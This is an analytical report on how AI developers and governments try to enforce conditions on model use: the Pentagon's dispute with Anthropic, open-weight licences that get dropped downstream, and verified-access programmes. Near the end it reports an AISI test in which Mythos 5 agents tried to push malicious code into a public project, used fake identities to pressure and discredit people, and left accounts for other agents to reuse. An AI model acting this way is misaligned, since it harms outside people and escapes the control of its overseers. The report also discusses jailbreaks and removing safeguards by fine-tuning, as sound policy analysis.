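| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
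| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate | Adequate |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Lin also held that section 3252 is about covert sabotage, and that a company doesn't become a saboteur by openly insisting on a contract term. The department had failed to explain why milder measures, such as ending its use of Claude, wouldn't be enough. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Lin's final order permanently blocks the government's measures but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

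In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The majority thought the restrictions and the dispute left the department reasonably unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

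The courts disagreed partly because of how the statutes are worded. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a system, which could include a supplier with no hostile intent. But the courts also disagreed about the department's motive, which the wording can't explain. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the appeals court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had seen no evidence of malice and called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

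On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Unless the full court changes the result, Anthropic remains excluded from the department's supply chain, although Lin blocked the wider ban. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that some lawyers have advised defence contractors to consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely.

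Other parts of the government have meanwhile taken an interest in Anthropic's newer models. Lin cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, was starting to use Mythos.

### What can the supplier see?

When Anthropic hosts Claude for the public, it can read suspicious conversations and close accounts. It can do neither on the department's systems. Lin's order describes an arrangement that gives Anthropic almost no information:

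- Anthropic supplies the model to the department or its main contractor, and cannot see the prompts.
- A monitoring program gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the program can't block anything.
- Anthropic can't alter a deployed model or shut it down.
- A new version reaches users only after the department and its cloud providers have tested it and the department has approved it.

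Lin calls the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If the department broke it, Anthropic would have to learn of the breach from a contractor, a journalist or the department itself. An Anthropic executive once questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, in a comment to a software vendor. Amodei then told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and nothing in the evidence showed that the company had tried to stop it.

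Anthropic defended itself in court against the charge of sabotage partly by showing that it couldn't enforce its own conditions. Michael had at first claimed that the company might shut off Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic explained how the models work, the government dropped that claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes.

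Refusals that Anthropic trains into a model go wherever the model goes and work even if Anthropic cannot see how the model is used. They are also what worried the appeals court. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into such refusals because it was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A developer that relied on trained refusals to enforce its conditions against the military would strengthen the argument that its product is a risk.

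A developer's best remaining leverage is probably its next model. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, said at the May hearing that AI three months from now would be "totally different from the AI of today". A department that wants to keep up has to come back to a supplier, much as an isotretinoin patient has to come back to the pharmacy every month. But the department can find another developer, while the patient can't easily find a pharmacy with looser rules.

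### Claude and the Minab strike

The war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order, when the department was still allowed to use Claude. The military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

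Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time of the Minab strike. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026), Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

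The strike may not have broken either of Anthropic's limits. If a person chose the target using bad intelligence, the strike was a terrible mistake but not autonomous warfare in the usual sense. Establishing whether a person really made the decision would require knowing who reviewed the target, what they saw and how long they took. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets at once, so the pace doesn't prove that the reviews were careless, but it makes records of those reviews more important.

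Anthropic has no access to those records. Congress could ask for them, but it would more likely check whether the military had obeyed the law than whether it had followed a supplier's usage policy. One practical advantage of an "any lawful use" clause is that the two checks would be nearly the same.

### Who should decide?

The department holds that a private company shouldn't be able to veto a lawful military operation. Voters can't remove the head of Anthropic as they can a president. The appeals court took a similar view. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes its conclusion that the president and the secretary of war must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". There is also a practical argument that if every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, officers would have to remember which model they could use for what.

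Anthropic holds that a company may decline to sell something for a purpose it considers wrong or unsafe. Anthropic knows more than its customers about how its models fail, and Amodei told the department that the limits came from this knowledge and not from "second-guessing" the department's military expertise. Legality is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret, and surveillance law may be years behind the technology.

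These positions conflict less than the public argument suggested. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Nobody disputes that the department may refuse to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, and it has a good case for refusing if it can't tolerate uncertainty during an operation. Its case for a ban that covered companies' unrelated business with Anthropic was much weaker, and the government conceded in court that no statute authorised such a ban.

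The rehearing will therefore matter to every developer that sells to the government. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. If the ruling stands, a developer that insists on a named prohibition risks losing both the military and its contractors as customers, and many developers will probably accept "any lawful use" instead. If Anthropic wins, developers can refuse more safely, but they still won't be able to see how the military uses models they have already supplied.

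## What happens to the conditions once weights can be downloaded?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it where the developer can't see, as the Pentagon does with Claude. The conditions also tend to disappear as copies spread, mostly because people who modify a model or build it into software don't pass them on. Developers and public authorities can still pressure businesses that need customers and a good reputation, but they have very little power over anonymous individuals or foreign armies.

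### From the official page to the finished app

StarCoder is an open-weight model that writes computer code. Its licence forbids certain uses and, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), has a flow-down clause much like Stable Diffusion's. A licence quoted in *Stronger Together* (2023) extends the duty to pass on use restrictions to people who offer a model through a website without sharing the file.

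Suppose a programmer fine-tunes StarCoder on banking software. A stranger compresses the result so that it runs on a laptop and uploads the smaller copy, which a start-up then builds into an app. All three have to pass on the restrictions, but nothing stops them from leaving the restrictions out.

Licence paperwork is often incomplete before anyone changes a model. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Even these licences require people to pass on the text and the copyright notice. When a model did come with both, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. Keeping a notice takes almost no effort, so most of these developers were probably careless rather than trying to escape an obligation.

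More conditions are lost when people fine-tune a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 320,065 cases in which someone derived one Hugging Face model from another. The licence changed in 15% of them, mostly towards fewer restrictions. When models under Google's Gemma terms changed licence, they most often ended up under Apache 2.0 or MIT, although the Gemma terms required people to give every recipient a copy of them. On average, the new model's documentation was about half as long as the original's.

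The 15% figure covers all licences, including permissive ones that have few conditions to lose. Xu and colleagues followed only models with ethical restrictions, and the halving rate they found is equivalent to a loss of about 41% at each step.

When the stranger uploads the compressed copy, they can enter any licence, which Hugging Face will display, or leave the field blank. About 65% of the models on the site have no recognisable licence label.

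Licence restrictions are most likely to be dropped at the last step, when a developer builds the model into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub, where programmers publish software, for code that loads any of 9,112 popular models. In 35.5% of the 362,424 cases they compared, the application's licence conflicted with the model's. In most of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, such as a RAIL or Llama's, and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of applications kept the AI-specific terms.

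A company that checks its software with conventional tools may not notice the problem. Under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which don't cover AI-specific licences, the conflict rate was just 3.2%. But many developers could fix the conflict easily, since the researchers' tool found at least one compatible licence for the application in 86.4% of the conflicts.

In July 2026 the same group published *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), which traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. AI-specific licences survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application, whereas permissive licences survived the whole chain 95.1% of the time. Of 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's terms. The newer study covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on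 Hugging Face, so the rise from 0.4% to 4.2% doesn't mean that people have become more careful.

Both studies compare labels, so they probably overstate how often people break a licence. Many GitHub projects use a line of code to download the model from Hugging Face when the program runs, rather than including a copy. The programmer who wrote that line hasn't distributed the model, and a permissive licence on the program's code may not break any rule. But someone who runs the program can download the model without seeing its page or its restrictions.

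### The undressing websites

Stable Diffusion's licence prohibited harassment, but people adapted the model to make sexual images of real women. Its developers don't appear to have sued anyone for breaking the licence. Public authorities brought the lawsuits, under other laws.

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites* reports that the sites had attracted 200 million visitors in the first half of that year. The city attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) attributes the spread of such sites to adapted "open-source" image models but bases its claims on public law. The city argued that the operators had violated California's ban on unlawful business practices by breaking state and federal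 laws against distributing intimate images without consent. It therefore didn't have to prove that anyone had accepted a licence or owned the weights.

Most of the websites had their own use condition, which told users to get the consent of the person in the photograph. But according to the complaint, they accepted any picture and never checked for consent. One advertised that it could "undress any photo".

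The first results came in 2025. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reports that the company Briver agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again. By June 2025, ten sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. Some companies that register web addresses helped take sites down.

*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that by February 2026 a second defendant had settled and that 11 sites had shut down, at least in California. The city expected default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond, against at least three companies. It was still trying to serve legal papers on a man who, according to the complaint, lives in China.

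A default judgment can be useful even if the defendant never pays. When the city filed the case, Fortune (2024) quoted Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, who pointed out that the city could use such a judgment to get orders affecting domain registrars, web hosts and payment processors. Those orders could close a site even if its owner never appeared in court, but the owner could still open another. Two defendants in Spain had already moved their undressing feature to a new website in 2024 and assured customers that the functions and prices would stay the same.

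Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, later used a court order to seize the web addresses themselves. The September 2026 seizure covered 12 sites that sold fake pornography of about 1,200 people (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The case began with a complaint from one victim (Lane, *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, 2026). Prosecutors hadn't charged anyone, and Bragg acknowledged that many similar sites were still running.

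These cases took away the operators' websites but not the models. The San Francisco complaint notes that when a developer adds safeguards to a new release, the earlier releases and their pornographic versions keep circulating.

### Hosts, app stores and payments

Someone can run a copied model at home without anyone's cooperation. But to share it widely or sell access to it, they usually need a hosting site, an app store or a way to take payments, and the companies that provide these can refuse service without proving anything in court.

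A licence can have practical force without a lawsuit if a platform that hosts models chooses to apply it. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how one such platform, Hugging Face, took down models related to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023, including one called "XiJinPing Singing". In explaining a takedown, its staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence. But a platform may choose badly or under political pressure, and the public may not learn why. Hugging Face at first redacted its record of the takedown request, and partly restored the text only after journalists reported on the case. As of November 2023, its public list contained just ten takedown requests from governments and industry.

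Removing models from one site may also just send people to another. Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. It was the main host of the person-specific models that Hawkins and colleagues counted. That July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban still made these models harder for casual users to find.

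App stores have more control over an app because they also handle its payments. In July 2026 Chiu wrote to Apple and Google demanding that they remove 13 apps that could make sexual deepfakes. Many people had probably installed them as harmless entertainment, since the apps were broadly advertised as face-swapping tools. According to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google* (2026), eight were in Apple's store and five in Google's. 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps* reports that Apple removed three and contacted the developers of four others about breaches of its rules.

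Apple's rules already prohibited such apps, but an investigation in April had found that the store's search suggestions and advertisements led people to them. Chiu accused both companies of earning millions of dollars from their share of the payments, so the companies best placed to enforce the rule also had a financial reason not to search closely for violations.

A developer can also control who first receives the weights. With a gated download, people must log in and accept the terms, and sometimes wait for approval, before they get the file. In the July study, Jewitt and colleagues recommend gates or contracts to rights holders who need people downstream to comply, because labels rarely survive. A gate gives the developer a record of who agreed to what, but only for the first recipient. In February 2023 Meta limited the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within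 about a week someone had leaked them on a public forum.

### Cursor and the missing name

On 19 March 2026 Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. A developer then found "kimi-k2p5" in Composer 2's technical name. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026) reports that attention quickly moved from Composer's performance and low price to its origin and licence.

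According to *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*, the developer's post had 444,000 views within a day. Yulun Du, a senior researcher at Moonshot, publicly asked why Cursor wasn't respecting the licence or paying fees. Du's team had tested Composer's tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for the model, and found it identical to Kimi's.

*What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* quotes the clause at issue. The clause has the same thresholds as the one for Kimi K2 and requires large commercial products to display the name "Kimi K2.5". Cursor had announced in November 2025 that its annual revenue exceeded $1 billion, well above the threshold, but its product showed only the name "Composer 2".

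Moonshot's employees then deleted their posts. *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5* recounts that Cursor acknowledged using Kimi, and that Moonshot confirmed Cursor had access through a hosting company, Fireworks, under an "authorized commercial partnership". The partnership may have had different terms from the public licence, so it isn't clear that Cursor broke any rule. Some of Moonshot's staff apparently didn't know about the partnership.

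Publicity still got Cursor to name the model within days, much faster than a lawsuit would have. It helped that anyone could see whether the product named the model, and that Cursor had customers and a reputation to worry about. Publicity would be less effective against an anonymous user who broke a ban on harassment, because the violation would be harder to check and the user would have no customers or reputation to protect.

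The matching tokenizer worked as a rough fingerprint, a feature that identifies which model another one came from. A developer can also add a fingerprint deliberately, for example by training the model to give an odd answer to a secret question. McDuff and colleagues suggest that fingerprints, along with hidden marks in a model's output, could help developers find violations. But they consider the current tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking", especially for academics and small organisations that can't afford to monitor their models. Fingerprints also only show where a model came from. Moonshot could use one to prove that a website runs on Kimi, but would need other evidence to show what the website's customers do with the model.

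### Can safeguards outlast the download?

People who have a model's weights can usually remove its built-in safeguards. In 2025 Henderson and Lemley knew of no reliable way to prevent harmful changes to an open-weight model, though they cited research that might make such changes harder and more expensive.

Some researchers have tried to train models so that later fine-tuning can't easily restore a forbidden ability. Such defences are easy to overrate. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues retested two and found that small changes in how an attacker fine-tunes the model could defeat them.

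Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. When they then tried to teach the models the missing material, the models showed substantial resistance to as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. This was more than ten times better than earlier defences, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, so a search tool could supply some of what the filter had removed.

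The models in this experiment were small, with 6.9 billion weights, and an attacker with more data and computing power might still succeed. The method also works only for abilities that depend on unusual knowledge. Henderson and Lemley point out that a phishing email can look identical to a harmless one, so a developer couldn't remove a model's ability to write phishing emails without removing its ability to write ordinary ones. A developer could leave nudity out of an image model's training data, but fine-tuning could restore the ability to generate it, since nude photographs are much easier to find than instructions for making a biological weapon.

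### Who is within reach?

Conditions are easiest to enforce against identifiable firms, which have assets, contracts and lawyers. A firm's lawyer may reject a model with unclear terms even if its developer has never sued anyone. Jewitt and colleagues give two reasons for caution. In 2023, a court in Milan held that a company that broke an open-source software licence had lost its permission, so its commercial distribution became infringement. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books shows how expensive it can be to use material without the necessary rights. Neither case was about a model licence, but a cautious firm may not want to risk a court applying the same reasoning to one.

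The operators of undressing websites are harder to reach because they may hide their names or live abroad. But they need web addresses, payments and visitors, and authorities can interfere with all of these.

A hobbyist who keeps the pictures private doesn't depend on any of them, and Chae and colleagues note that open-weight developers often can't detect such use. If the hobbyist publishes a picture or a fine-tuned model, a host can remove it, and the victim or the police may be able to trace the hobbyist.

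A developer can do little to stop a foreign army from breaking its licence, even when the army has been identified. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into a tool called ChatBIT for answering military questions. Meta's policy prohibited military use, and the company called the project unauthorised, but it had no account to close and little prospect of enforcing its terms in China. Within days, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. Until then, the ban had probably done more to deter American contractors, who had reason to obey a licence, than the Chinese army.

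## How close do restricted AI releases come to restricted drugs?

A developer that keeps its weights private can choose its users in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI do this for their models' most dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. They check applicants fairly thoroughly, and they can cut off a user much faster than a drug company can. But unlike iPLEDGE, with its pregnancy tests, they don't require evidence before each use, and no regulator decides whether their rules are good enough.

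### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a group of organisations that maintain important software, instead of selling it to the public. The model was very good at finding security flaws, which helps both people who fix flaws and people who exploit them. Anthropic called the scheme Project Glasswing, named Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and gave access to over 40 other organisations.

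Anthropic looked for Project Glasswing members whose software would be catastrophic to lose. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 new members from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

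A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with no application required. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5 blocks some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests and routes those users to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also keeps Fable conversations for 30 days to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards.

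On 2 June Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for such a release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It may have finished the work later that week. American and British government testers had helped probe Fable's safeguards before the launch, but Anthropic alone decided that the safeguards were ready.

The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Approved users get Mythos, and everyone else gets Fable, which has stronger safeguards. A Fable user who finds an effective jailbreak may therefore get some of the capabilities that Mythos users had to apply for.

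### How Anthropic checks security professionals

Most applicants for Mythos now go through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic expanded in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply with a government-issued photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
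- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks that test a system's security. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

Suppose a small security firm wants to use Claude to test a hospital's network. It would have to go through roughly these steps:

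1. The firm shows that it has been registered for at least a year, advertises testing services and employs at least two testers with recognised certifications. It also supplies a recent statement of work, test report or client reference.
2. It attests that it has certain security controls, including background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.
3. Once Anthropic approves it for work on its own systems, the firm applies again for permission to serve clients. Its own staff must operate the model and review whatever the hospital receives.
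4. An administrator gives access to the team named in the application. If the firm exceeds 75 users, it loses access everywhere until it is back under the limit.
5. A tester asks Claude to write code that exploits a weakness in the hospital's login page. Claude's remaining safeguards check the request, and Anthropic normally keeps the conversation.

The hospital plays no part in these steps. Anthropic forbids unauthorised testing, but its published requirements don't include proof of each client's permission. The approval in the third step covers a whole service, so the firm can take on another hospital without applying again.

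If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion". Human reviewers normally look at what the automated systems flag. But some organisations were already exempt from data retention and can remain so, which makes it harder to investigate them later.

Anthropic may also refuse an applicant who has done nothing wrong. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists possible reasons, such as the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over access. In it, Anthropic also promises more caution towards organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. Project Glasswing's members, by contrast, move into the top tier without a new review for current models.

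Life scientists can now apply to use Mythos through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic worked with the US government on this route because Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI's scheme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Adults can apply individually for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on some models. Daybreak Red, for advanced testing, is normally open only to businesses. The strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval and accepts requests only from approved network addresses. OpenAI leaves the reduced refusals off by default, so a company can keep its ordinary work under the usual safeguards.

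Individuals must pass an identity check that includes a government ID. Since September 2026 they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. People who don't comply return to standard access.

The contract is tougher than an ordinary usage policy. Under the terms OpenAI used for companies in August 2026, a false statement in the application is a material breach, and the customer must report suspected misuse immediately. The customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a successful claim over use that broke the terms. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. The duty to cover costs partly solves the problem that a developer suing over misuse often has no loss of its own to claim, but the victim must still make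 a claim first.

OpenAI has two schemes for biology. In April 2026 it launched a life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, for selected organisations. The first customers included Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Request access* requires applicants to show that their research has clear public benefit and that they give access only to people with an approved need. The other scheme, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, covers its mainstream models and requires the research to fit the institution's mission.

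| | Anthropic, cybersecurity | OpenAI, cybersecurity | OpenAI, biology (mainstream models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations; individuals for the lowest tier | Organisations; individuals for the lower tier | Organisations |
| What the developer checks | Identity, type of work, security controls; evidence of skill for Red Team Access | Identity, intended use, security capabilities | Identity, affiliation, purpose, controls on insiders |
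| Who watches for misuse | Anthropic's automated systems and reviewers | OpenAI's remaining safeguards; the customer must report problems immediately | A named person at the customer, which must report problems within 24 hours |
| How access ends | Anthropic withdraws it | OpenAI suspends or ends it, without a refund | OpenAI suspends or ends it, without a refund |

### The six ETASU and their AI counterparts

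The cybersecurity programmes have something similar to most of the elements to assure safe use (ETASU) in a REMS:

| Element in a REMS | AI counterpart | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Certified prescriber | Exists | The developer verifies the user, and Anthropic wants evidence of skill for Red Team Access |
| Certified dispenser | Partial | The developer supplies the model itself, but Anthropic approves security firms that use it for clients |
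| Approved setting | Partial | Access works only in approved accounts, but customers vouch for many of their own security controls |
| Evidence of safe use | Missing | Users promise to test only systems they may test, but needn't prove it each time |
| Monitoring | Partial | The developer can check requests, but not what users do with the answers |
| Registry | Partial | The developer knows which customers have access, but its published rules don't require a list of the systems they test |

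Anthropic's programme lacks the most important element, a check that each use meets the conditions. Anthropic establishes that a firm is a real security company, then relies on the firm to do only what its clients have permitted. The first programme for fast-acting fentanyl had much the same weakness, because it checked enrolment but not whether patients were opioid-tolerant.

Anthropic could probably close some of this gap. Permission to test a network is easier to document than most purposes, because the hospital could sign an authorisation and confirm it directly. The extra step would delay urgent work, and it would make little sense for a volunteer checking published code. But Anthropic could require it only for attacks on live systems that belong to someone else.

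A REMS also divides the work between a prescriber and a pharmacist, and either can stop the process. Under the AI programmes, the customer decides what to do with the model, and the developer both sells access and checks the customer.

As the host, Anthropic can still refuse individual requests from approved users. Even its most trusted users may not use its models for extortion or denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website until it stops working. If its classifiers detect such use, Anthropic can block it without first judging whether the user is honest.

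### Who decides whether the rules are good enough?

The FDA has to approve a REMS, but Anthropic and OpenAI write their own programmes, choose the users, look for violations and decide what to do about them. They can also change the rules. Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three tiers in October, and OpenAI can amend its biology terms by posting a new version with reasonable notice.

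The US government does have some influence. It reviews applications for Specialized Access, and in June it showed that it could stop a release altogether. Three days after Fable 5 came out, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

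According to Anthropic, the letter containing the order didn't specify the government's concern. The company believed that the government had learned of a jailbreak, and argued that the jailbreak revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic isn't a neutral witness, but if its account is right, the order differed sharply from a REMS, whose restrictions the FDA has to publish and explain.

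The government later lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval, and Turner reports in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that the company was preparing to restore Fable 5 worldwide. So the government can decide who gets a model, at least for a while, without approving any conditions for its use.

Unlike a REMS, the AI programmes also have no deadline for assessment. REMS assessments have often been poor, but they at least gave the FDA a reason to ask for better data. A useful assessment of the AI programmes would report how many applicants the developer refused, how many approved users it removed and why, and how often safeguards blocked legitimate work. Neither developer has committed in its published rules to releasing these figures on a schedule.

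Developers have mixed incentives here. Each approved customer brings in money, but a serious attack with Mythos would embarrass Anthropic and might lead to another government order. A developer may also be too strict with the wrong people. Axios points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Anthropic competes with some of those defenders, since it sells its own scanner, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2.

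Other companies need Anthropic's approval for each security product they build on these models, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also says the company is working with security firms to add Mythos 5 to their products. There may be good safety reasons for these restrictions, but drug companies also cited safety when they withheld samples from generic competitors.

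### What happens when a competitor has no conditions?

The restrictions on a medicine also cover its generic versions, but an AI developer that builds a model as capable as Mythos doesn't have to copy Anthropic's programme. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. This was a forecast, and Anthropic has an interest in how people see its rivals. At least one rival, OpenAI, has also restricted its specialised cyber models.

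If a comparable model becomes freely available, Anthropic's restrictions will inconvenience honest users more than attackers, who can use the other model. Restricting Mythos may still have been worthwhile. By June the first Glasswing members had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 security flaws of high or critical severity. Once an organisation fixes a flaw, a freely available model can't help anyone exploit it there.

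Temporary restrictions can achieve more in cybersecurity than in medicine. Isotretinoin will be as dangerous to a foetus next year as it is now, so restricting it temporarily would only postpone the harm. Restricting an AI model for even a few months can reduce the eventual harm from cyberattacks if defenders use the time well. But Anthropic reports that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing software flaws, so finding 10,000 flaws is worth much less than repairing them.

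### What can outside evaluators add?

Developers let some outsiders test their models and safeguards. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Such tests can show what a model can do and how easily its safeguards fail, but they reveal little about how approved customers use it.

An evaluator embedded in the company, with access to its staff and internal records, can learn much more. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, received this kind of access to investigate incidents in which Claude was mistakenly connected to the internet during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed.

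Similar access could give hosted models a rough equivalent of the insurance claims that exposed the fentanyl programme. An evaluator could take a random sample of conversations from approved users and count the violations that the developer's systems missed. This wouldn't work for customers whose conversations the developer doesn't keep, and a transcript often can't show whether a hospital gave permission.

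Access alone doesn't give an evaluator any power over the company. METR could conclude that a programme was too weak, but it couldn't fine Anthropic or keep a model off the market, whereas the FDA can fine a sponsor and keep its medicine off the market. METR also needs the company's permission to get access. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may hesitate to criticise the company, though one that never criticised anyone would soon lose its value to the public. Legal power isn't enough either, as the FDA's slow response to the fentanyl data showed.

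### When the model itself misbehaves

All of these programmes are designed mainly to keep a powerful model away from people who would misuse it. In July 2026 a test at AISI went wrong even though the user was legitimate. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute asked AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure what the models could do, AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access.

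In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. It also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

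SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student in Texas warned the maintainer that the code was malicious, and that the agent used another fake account to try to discredit the student. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful.

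AISI would have passed almost any check on who may use a model. It is a government body, it was testing the models for safety, and as a trusted partner it was allowed to switch off the classifiers. Nobody there wanted to attack a software project, so certifying the user and approving the purpose would not have prevented what happened.

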